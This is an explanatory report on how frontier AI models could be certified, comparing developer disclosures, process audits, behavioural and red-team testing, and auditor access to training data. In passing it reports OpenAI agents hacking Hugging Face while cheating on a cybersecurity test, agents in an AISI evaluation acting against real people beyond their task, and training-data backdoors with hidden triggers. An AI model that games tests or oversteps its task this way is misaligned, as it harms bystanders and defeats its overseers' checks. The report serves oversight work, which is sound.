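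Signing the Code doesn't seem to make developers more open about data. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector use, scored the documentation of 39 models. Signatories' models averaged 45.1% on training and data, compared with 51.2% for the others, probably because more of the non-signatories' models have open weights, and developers of open-weight models tend to document more.

A certifier also has to decide which documents count. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined what 26 code-writing models disclose about the ethical sourcing of their data. The models averaged 1.77 out of 5 on their model cards alone, and 2.82 when the researchers followed the cards' references to other documents. A certifier who reads only the model card could fail a developer for omitting information that it had published in a linked document.

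### Who would notice a false answer

All these scores measure whether developers answered the questions, so a developer could get full marks with false answers. The European Commission says that the AI Office may verify whether a developer has filled in the summary correctly, but will not check whether particular content went into training. Three civil society groups argued in a November 2026 open letter that the most demanding duties for frontier developers rest on self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

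Defenders of documents reply that nobody has to check every entry if lying is expensive enough. Suppose that a false statement has a one-in-twenty chance of being discovered. The maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, so the lie has an expected cost of up to €30 million. In Illinois, where the maximum for a first violation is $1 million, the expected cost is at most $50,000, which would hardly deter a frontier developer. Lawsuits and loss of reputation would add to both figures.

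The chance of exposure isn't negligible either. Illinois protects some whistleblowers, and developers that redact a transparency report must keep the original text for five years, so a later auditor can compare it with the company's internal records. American regulators have taken companies to court over false privacy seals. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission has used its new powers to demand information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright.

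The training summaries give this reply some support. In 2025, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI and Google published only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. By December 2026, both companies had published summaries for several models. Some of the increase comes from better searching and newly released models, but the threat of fines probably helped. The threat has done less to improve the summaries' quality, since most large developers still get Cs and Ds.

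Liability for false statements also gives companies a reason to be vague. The AI Accountability Lab criticises Microsoft for writing that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which is true whether or not the company used them. A separate California law on training data requires only a "high-level summary", and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad. The threat of punishment for false statements has little effect when companies can answer this vaguely. A form can limit the problem by asking for a yes or no, a number or a date, and by counting a vague answer as a missing one.

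### The four example claims on paper

Documents support the process claim best. If the safety framework requires certain tests and approvals before a release, the developer can list each one with its date, its result and the person responsible. A certifier can compare that list with the framework and find missing steps. Establishing that the steps happened as described requires an audit of the company's records.

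These documents can also help with the identity claim. The Model Documentation Form includes an entry for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the fingerprint and check that it matches. Customers who use a model over the internet don't have access to the files, so they have only the developer's word that the version name still refers to the same model.

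For the behaviour claim, a system card can report which biological tests the developer ran, the threshold it set and the results. This helps a certifier who wants to repeat the tests, but Wan and colleagues found that companies often give too little detail for outsiders to do so. They also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. A model that has already seen the questions may score higher than it should.

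The training claim gets the least support. A developer can declare that it filtered out hazardous biology documents before pretraining, describe the filter and state how much it removed. It can face penalties if any of this is false. From these documents alone, a certifier can't tell whether the filter ran on the whole dataset or how many hazardous documents it missed. The certifier could honestly certify only that the developer has made the declaration, in enough detail that someone with access to the data could disprove it if it were false.

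## The case for auditing the developer's processes

A developer's signed declaration is worth more if someone compares it with the company's internal records. In a process audit, an outsider checks whether the developer's staff kept the company's promises about testing, approval, security and reporting. Nearly all the evidence for this is outside the training data.

The main argument for auditing a developer's processes is that harm comes from people's decisions as well as from models. Before a dangerous model reaches a criminal, somebody has usually misread a test result, approved a release too early or left the weights poorly protected. Some mistakes happen before there is a product to test. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat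 on a cybersecurity test. A certificate for the models on sale would not have covered this, but a process auditor could have asked who had checked that the test environment was sealed and who was watching the agents.

Decisions also leave records, which are hard to falsify consistently. A manager could forge one approval, but would find it much harder to make it match the server logs and what five colleagues remember. Findings about decision-making also stay relevant for longer. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, judge that audits of governance (who decides what, and who can overrule them) go out of date slowly. Audits of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its refusals.

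### How a process audit works

A safety framework might promise that a specialist team will test every new model for biological-weapons capabilities and that a safety officer will approve the results before release.

The auditor first sets the criteria by turning each of the developer's promises into a statement that evidence could show to be false. For example, "adequate testing" is too vague to check, but it could become a statement that the team tested the final version of the model and finished before the release date. The auditor and the developer need to agree on these statements before the auditor examines any records, so that the developer can't reinterpret a promise after breaking it.

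Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is ahead of the science, because AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. She is right about statements such as "the risk of losing control of this model is low", but her objection applies much less to a promise that a named person will approve a test.

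Next, the auditor maps the controls. A control is a step that prevents or catches a failure, such as release software that blocks a launch until the officer has approved it. The auditor follows one release from start to finish, noting every control and who is responsible for it. This usually reveals promises that no control enforces.

The auditor then asks whether each control would work if everybody followed it. If the officer reports to the head of sales, or an executive can bypass the block without leaving a record, the control is poorly designed, even if it is well documented.

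A well-designed control can still fail in use, so the auditor also tests whether it worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor samples past records and compares them with independent evidence, such as by checking an approval's date against the server log of the launch. The auditor may also ask someone to try launching an unapproved model in a test environment.

Interviews help auditors find where staff don't follow the written procedure. An auditor might ask a tester what happened the last time results were late. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers, but warns that some will censor themselves.

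Finally, the auditor classifies the deviations by severity and reports them. An approval signed a day late after complete tests is minor, while a release without tests is serious even if it happened once. According to Cooley, Illinois requires the auditor to identify material deviations, assess internal controls and governance, and recommend improvements where appropriate. A useful report also lists the period covered, the records examined and anything the auditor asked for but did not get.

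### How many records to check

Auditors rarely read every record, so they need to know how much a clean sample proves. Suppose that a share p of the records is deviant and the auditor picks n of them at random. Each pick is clean with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n look clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the records are deviant, the chance that 59 random records all look clean is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. An auditor who samples 59 records at random and finds them all clean can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of records are deviant. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean records. For a limit of p, the sample needed is approximately 3 divided by p. If the auditor finds one deviant record, the sample needed for the 5% limit rises from 59 to 93.

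The formula works only if the auditor picks records at random from a complete list. A developer that chooses the records itself, or never wrote down the embarrassing ones, can produce a sample that shows no problems. An auditor can guard against this by starting with a list of the models running on the company's servers and asking for the record of each one's approval.

Sampling suits routine controls, such as reviews of who has access to the model weights, because a developer may have thousands of records of them. But it is likely to miss rare, serious failures. If one record in 1,000 contains evidence of such a failure, an auditor who reads 59 has a 94% chance of missing it. A developer has few major releases in a year, so the auditor should check all of them.

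### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a useful model for this kind of audit. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and internal checks an organisation uses to govern its AI work. A certification body examines the system, usually issues a three-year certificate and returns each year for a shorter check.

The certificate means the company has such a system and runs it. Like other management certificates, it doesn't cover the products themselves, and the company largely decides how much risk to accept. The standard's controls include recording where data came from and how staff prepared it. An auditor can therefore confirm that the company keeps these records without confirming what is in the dataset. The certificate may also cover only some of the company's activities, so readers should check its scope.

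SOC 2 comes from the American accountancy profession and results in an accountant's report, though companies often call it a certification. The accountant checks a company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

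A developer could introduce a release block in March, get a clean type I report in April and start bypassing the block in May. A type II audit would have a good chance of catching the bypass, so it is the better template for checking a safety framework. But a clean type II report on security would show only that the company controls who can download a model's weights, not how much the model could help a bioterrorist.

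Gomez and colleagues note that frontier developers already use ISO and SOC 2 certifications for security. In December 2025 they found little evidence that outside assurance covered a developer's governance as a whole or its compliance with its safety framework.

### Compliance reviews and internal audit

Homewood and colleagues propose third-party compliance reviews to check whether a company follows its safety framework. They distinguish these from adequacy reviews, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework would keep risk acceptable. Compliance is usually easier to judge, but a company can comply fully with a weak framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews.

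The options in the proposal vary widely in how much work they involve. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads public documents and organisation charts, and the developer only acknowledges that a review took place. In the comprehensive version, domain experts join the accountants for an annual review that also covers internal reports, staff interviews, code and monitoring systems. The developer publishes a summary, gives detailed results privately to key stakeholders and delays certain actions until it complies in the most important areas. Both are third-party reviews, but the minimalist one would give outsiders almost no reason for confidence.

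Giving reviewers access also carries a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, logging which files they open, limiting each person's access and keeping the most sensitive documents in supervised reading rooms. These precautions make reviews slower and more expensive, but banks and cloud providers already accept similar ones.

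An internal audit team could do much of the same work all year. These auditors are usually employees, but they report directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. Gomez and colleagues quote an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so a developer could release three models between annual external reviews. They see advantages in a hybrid in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and decides who may see which secrets.

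Internal auditors can be very well informed, but they depend on the company for their jobs, so they can't certify it. An outside certifier could use their work after repeating some of their tests, which would leave more time for the areas where mistakes would be most dangerous.

### What reviewers found at Anthropic

Outside reviewers have already worked inside frontier developers, mostly to test the companies' arguments about risk and much less to sample records for compliance. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has done much of this outside review. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models.

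In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and a draft internal critique of it, and interviewed key employees. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions its argument depended on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

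METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. The main limitation was that METR depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review. METR (2026) carried out a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted report.

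Another review of Opus 4.6 shows what access can add. Anthropic had argued that the model was far from automating research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold, roughly that it could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had first given answers suggesting it might, and Anthropic had followed up with them.

Anthropic told the reviewers in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* calls the published claim inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. The reviewers also objected that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", a range that includes a great deal of risk. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of outside evidence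 such as its own tests and months of public use. It judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion.

That review ran from 6 March to 27 April 2026. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, but did neither. In the same period, METR tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so that it could assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

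The most intensive review of Anthropic also had the heaviest redactions. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the review involved about two and a half full-time staff, fifteen interviews, and internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

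METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speedup could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's conclusions.

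METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company wrote publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, but said in the private version that the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor who had read only the public report would have found it much harder to judge whether they had.

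### What reviewers examined at OpenAI

METR has done narrower reviews at OpenAI. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained them to behave dangerously to estimate how much harm an attacker might do with them. METR reviewed the methodology without payment and published a summary in October. Such a review can show whether a testing plan is sensible, but an auditor would need the test logs to confirm that the company carried it out.

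After the Hugging Face attack, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. METR published its report on 26 August 2026. The investigation covered only part of what an auditor would want to know about OpenAI's safeguards.

METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for this work, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Few nonprofits could easily have paid that much themselves. METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Such a model might miss the same warning signs, so the investigators would have needed to check its readings against another model or by hand.

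### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. McCandlish says METR's study of research speed began well before this pledge and is separate from it.

Anthropic has partly carried out its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits, but not training data, so METR's access to training data may depend on what those risk assessors can see.

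Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings, as it could in the spring, but it can still require narrowly defined redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted text. METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest and needs approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, the part closest to the example behaviour claim.

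Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Reuters had earlier found that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Both companies still choose their own evaluators.

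### Right about a part, wrong about the company

An auditor can check every release approval correctly and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole organisation by one component an abstraction error. If the auditor examines only public releases and the danger comes from agents being tested internally, the audit will be accurate but largely irrelevant. A developer that sets the audit's scope can also steer the auditor towards its best-run department.

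Incomplete information can mislead even a well-informed reviewer. During its long assessment at Anthropic, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow AI progress as it received more detailed information. A reviewer who had stopped after the first month might have reached a different conclusion, even though the data was accurate.

The usual proposal is to audit the whole organisation, including security, hardware, internal use of models and how managers make decisions. This helps, but no auditor can examine everything. Auditors also depend heavily on what the company tells them, particularly at the lower assurance levels. The auditor should at least choose the samples, and the certificate should list the activities it covers.

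The certificate also needs an end date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. For example, a certificate could lapse if the company changes who approves its releases, even if the next annual audit is months away.

### Which claims a process audit can certify

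Audits are well suited to checking claims about a developer's processes. If the developer's safety framework is specific and the auditor sees the records behind every release, the auditor can certify that the developer followed the framework during a stated period and list any exceptions. With good evidence, such an audit could provide reasonable assurance.

To check the identity claim, the auditor can examine records of which model version the certifier tested, which one the company launched, and who approved any later change. An engineer should also compare the weight files, because a record may contain the wrong version number.

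A process audit can support only part of the behaviour claim. The auditor can certify that the company ran its biological tests as described and didn't leave out unfavourable results. Whether those results show that the model stays below the stated threshold depends on the quality of the tests, so the auditor would have to assess the tests separately or repeat them.

Auditors can also certify only part of the training claim. They can use the filter's code, its run logs and the number of documents it removed to certify that the company ran the filter on the files listed in those logs. This access seems realistic, since METR's reviewers in 2025 read details of Anthropic's data filtering that the company had redacted from the public report. Certifying the stronger claim, that few hazardous documents remained, still requires examining the data itself.

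## The case for certifying the model by testing it

A model affects the public through its behaviour, so a certifier could test that behaviour without examining the training data. Similarly, a crash-test laboratory drives a car into a barrier and measures the damage, and it doesn't need the steelmaker's records.

Testing a model captures the combined effect of every stage of its training, including any that the developer documented badly. Certifiers couldn't get this from the training data, even if developers shared it. Nobody can search 22 trillion tokens and work out whether the resulting model could help a novice make a weapon, and two models with the same pretraining data can differ greatly after post-training. A second tester can also repeat a test, so the result depends less on the developer's honesty.

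Even specialists' forecasts are a poor substitute for tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to break in. Two such models had broken in by 1 December.

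### The developers' version

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own work by re-running its tests, reviewing the tests' design or examining how the developer drew conclusions from the results. They can apply their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They can also lend expertise to the developer's internal team, but an assessor who helps with the work shouldn't certify it.

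In a report, the Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and lists training data and model weights among the property to protect. This is a sensible default, since every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. However, a developer that decides for itself what is necessary may give assessors too little. The Forum also describes training for good behaviour as often shallow, leaving harmful capabilities accessible, and accepts that a version of the model with limited safety training may help assessors find them.

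The report also concedes that exact replication is hard. Assessors may need a nearly identical version of the model, along with the original prompts and scoring rules, and a model's answers vary between runs.

### How a certification test works

The example behaviour claim is that the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons above a stated threshold. The certifier has to define "meaningful help" as a number before testing starts, or the developer can dispute the definition afterwards. The certifier could give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory tasks, which need skills similar to those used in making biological weapons. One group could use the model and a search engine, and the other only the search engine. The claim could then be that the model raises the success rate by less than ten percentage points. A public authority should probably set that figure, because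 how much help to tolerate is a political judgement.

Choosing the tasks requires specialists. A quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology, which is far less than someone needs to make a weapon. The tasks should cover the steps that usually stop novices.

The certifier then tests the model with its safeguards on, as ordinary customers use it, and again with them off, as someone who stole the weights could use it.

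A test done with little effort can make a model look safer than it is. The tester should give the model suitable tools, enough computing time and several attempts, plus human help if someone misusing the model would have it. A more skilful tester might still get the model to do more, so a low score shows only the minimum that the model can do.

The group without the model provides the human baseline, and the difference between the groups has a margin of error. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 36% succeed with the model and 30% without it. The difference is 6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +19. A certificate that gave only the 6 points would be misleading, because the certifier can't rule out that the model raises the success rate by ten points or more. Ruling that out would take more than 1,000 people in each group.

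White-box access helps the tester find out why a model didn't give a dangerous answer. If a little retraining brings back a missing ability, the model probably had the knowledge and had only learned to refuse. The tester can also calculate which changes to a prompt bring the model closest to a harmful answer, which is much faster than guessing. A developer could allow all this on its own premises, so the weights would never leave the building.

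### What a clean result proves

Suppose a certifier sends a model 3,000 independent prompts, drawn at random from the kinds of request that customers make, and gets no harmful answers. By the formula for clean audit records, the certifier can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the model receives 10 million similar requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 harmful answers a day. The true number may be much lower, but this test can't show it. Lowering the upper bound to ten a day would take about 3 million prompts with no harmful answers.

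Software has to grade 3,000 answers, and its mistakes weaken the result. If it misses one harmful answer in five and finds none in the 3,000, the certifier can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.125%. The prompts also have to be independent. A certifier who rewords 30 questions a hundred times each may learn little more than from the original 30, which could show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, even if every answer were harmless.

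A model's failure rate on ordinary prompts is almost no guide to what a determined misuser could get from it. Such a person changes a request until it works, learns from each refusal and copies tricks that other people have published. Even without adapting their requests, someone who makes 3,000 attempts, each with an independent 0.1% chance of getting through, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A wording that succeeds may then work for everyone who knows it.

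To test for misuse, the certifier has to attack the safeguards and report how hard the attackers tried. It might report, for example, that ten specialists with 200 hours each failed to get past them. The certifier can't calculate a failure rate from that result, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when a wider range of people start trying.

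### How test questions get into training data

Closed training data harms testing most directly when the model has already seen the test. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen in several ways:

- Web crawlers copy published questions and answers, along with forum posts that discuss them.
- The people who wrote the test may have taken its questions from public material that developers also train on.
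- A model that has seen the questions may repeat them in synthetic data for another model.
- A tester who uses the developer's ordinary service hands over a copy of the questions, which the developer could keep and train on.
- A developer may add the questions deliberately to get a better score.

Contamination of a test of dangerous abilities usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer kind of mistake. But contamination of a refusal test makes the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse those particular prompts. A certifier would need both types of test to check the example behaviour claim.

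SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, shows how badly a respected test can fail. For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite parts of both when given only a problem's ID.

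OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required a setting that the problem never mentioned. The model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which mentioned the setting.

The audit also found that many of the tests were faulty. At least six engineers checked each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model with no inside knowledge would struggle to score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

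OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). A certifier should therefore have a test audited before relying on anyone's score on it.

### Inferring what a model has seen

If a model reproduces an obscure fix word for word, it was almost certainly trained on that fix. Membership inference tries to detect training data that the model doesn't reproduce. It usually relies on how much probability the model assigns to a text, since models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better. However, they also predict simple text well, whether or not they were trained on it.

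Researchers often score these methods by the chance that a method ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Some early results looked impressive because researchers had compared old Wikipedia articles with new ones, which a simple program could tell apart by their wording without using the model.

In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this flaw by using open models with a known training order. They paused each model partway through training and compared texts it had already seen with texts from the same shuffled collection that it had not yet seen. On models with up to 2.8 billion weights, six published methods scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none did significantly better than chance.

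A method that takes much more computing does somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small models on different samples of one dataset to compare how models behave with and without a given text. Their best score under typical training conditions was 0.699. For one model, training twice on half as much data raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744, so repeated texts are easier to detect. An outside certifier could hardly copy this approach, because it requires training many comparison models (128 in most of these experiments) on samples of the developer's closed data.

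Pooling weak signals from a thousand or more questions should work better than judging each question separately. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three such methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%. The best method compares the suspect questions with similar ones that the model has definitely not seen. In a trial with small samples, it was right in 28 of 32 checks, but it raised false alarms when the two sets differed in style. The researchers concluded that open records of where training data came from are still the most reliable evidence.

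Post-training makes contamination harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that later training can weaken the signs that detectors look for. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods don't work for questions that enter during reinforcement learning, but proposes a new method.

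Better statistics may not be enough. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point out that a fair accusation requires a known false-alarm rate. To calculate that rate, a tester would have to know how the model would have behaved without training on the text, and nobody outside the company can retrain a frontier model to find out.

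Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: long passages that the model recites, watermarks that the owner hid in the text, and random markers that the owner planted in it. For example, a certifier could add a random nine-digit number to a document before any developer collects it. There are a billion such numbers, so a model that wasn't trained on the document has at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking the true one among the thousand it rates most probable. The certifier has to plant the number in advance, so this doesn't work for documents that are already in circulation.

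### Private tests

A certifier can avoid most contamination by writing new questions and never publishing them. OpenAI recommends passwords for any test files that have to go online. It also recommends canary strings, which are unique markers that developers can use to identify a file and leave it out of training. These work only if developers filter for them. The certifier should also treat questions as used once the developer has had a chance to log them.

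The certifier could prepare for a later contamination check by writing twice as many questions as it needs and picking at random which half to use. Zarzecki and colleagues found that their best method needs an unseen, closely matched set of questions, which the unused half would provide. The check would require more than a thousand questions in each half and grey-box access to the model's word probabilities.

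Keeping a test private prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. SWE-bench Verified contained many flaws even though three experts had reviewed every problem before its release. A public agency or a second certifier should therefore check private tests. A new question may also closely resemble something in the training data, and a certifier that can't search the data has to record that possibility in its report.

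### What AISI could test

AISI's simulated network, Zero Energy, avoids much of the contamination problem. It is new, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find, so a model could hardly have memorised the solution. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

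Twelve successes in twelve runs give 95% confidence that the true success rate is above about 78%. Showing that a model lacks an ability takes far more runs, since twelve straight failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 22%.

The test was also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But no security staff were defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

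The results support OpenAI's own judgement that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold for cyber risk, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* notes. AISI could establish this much without knowing what data the models were trained on.

AISI's weakness is that its access depends on voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. According to an AISI letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Anthropic's position was that no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By mid-October, a British minister had announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A certifier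 legally required to reach a conclusion would need more reliable access.

Testing can also cause harm. In August, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring before resuming most of its work, as described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). According to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building a model. Tests of the finished model come too late to catch these risks.

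### Which claims testing can certify

Testing is the best way to certify the behaviour claim. The certificate should state the model version, the safeguards, the tasks, the testers' effort and the margin of error. A large random sample of ordinary use could support reasonable assurance that failures stay below a stated rate. For deliberate misuse, the certifier can report only that attackers with stated skills and time did not succeed, which is closer to limited assurance. Both conclusions assume that the model behaves the same way outside the test and that the developer hasn't changed it since.

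Testing gives some support to the claim that the product on sale uses the tested model. Comparing their answers can expose a large change, though it may miss a small one.

To check the process claim, a certifier can re-run the developer's tests and compare the results with the published ones. This can't show whether the right person approved the release, or whether the developer ran the tests before the release.

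Testing can disprove the training claim but can't certify it. If the model recites a hazardous biology paper that the filter should have removed, some of the material got through. If it recites nothing, and even retraining doesn't bring out the missing knowledge, the claim becomes more plausible, but the model may still have trained on many such papers without learning enough from them for the tests to detect.

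## The case for giving auditors access to training data

A certifier cannot use filter logs or tests of the finished model to determine how many hazardous documents the developer trained on. The obvious remedy is to let an auditor examine the training data. Supporters want auditors to be able to search the dataset, sample it or read parts of it under supervision, but they rarely ask for a copy.

### Why outputs are not enough

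Casper and colleagues note that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction. Auditors who can see only outputs have to guess which inputs matter. They will probably miss a backdoor, for example, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

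Information about development helps auditors design better tests, gives them clues about likely problems and lets them trace a problem to its source. If an attacker planted documents in the training data to create a backdoor, searching the data might reveal the trigger. Casper and colleagues also cite researchers who searched widely used open datasets and found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse content, that others had overlooked. This is good evidence that searches can uncover harmful material, but it doesn't show how often searching a closed dataset would change an audit's conclusion.

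Auditing an AI system's inputs and outputs doesn't help verify a developer's claim about what it left out of the training data. Google may have been right when it told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs, but that argument covers only performance.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what auditors miss without access to training. OpenAI reported that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that the training then reinforced it. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded how the behaviour arose during training. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the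 agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but they couldn't check OpenAI's account of the cause.

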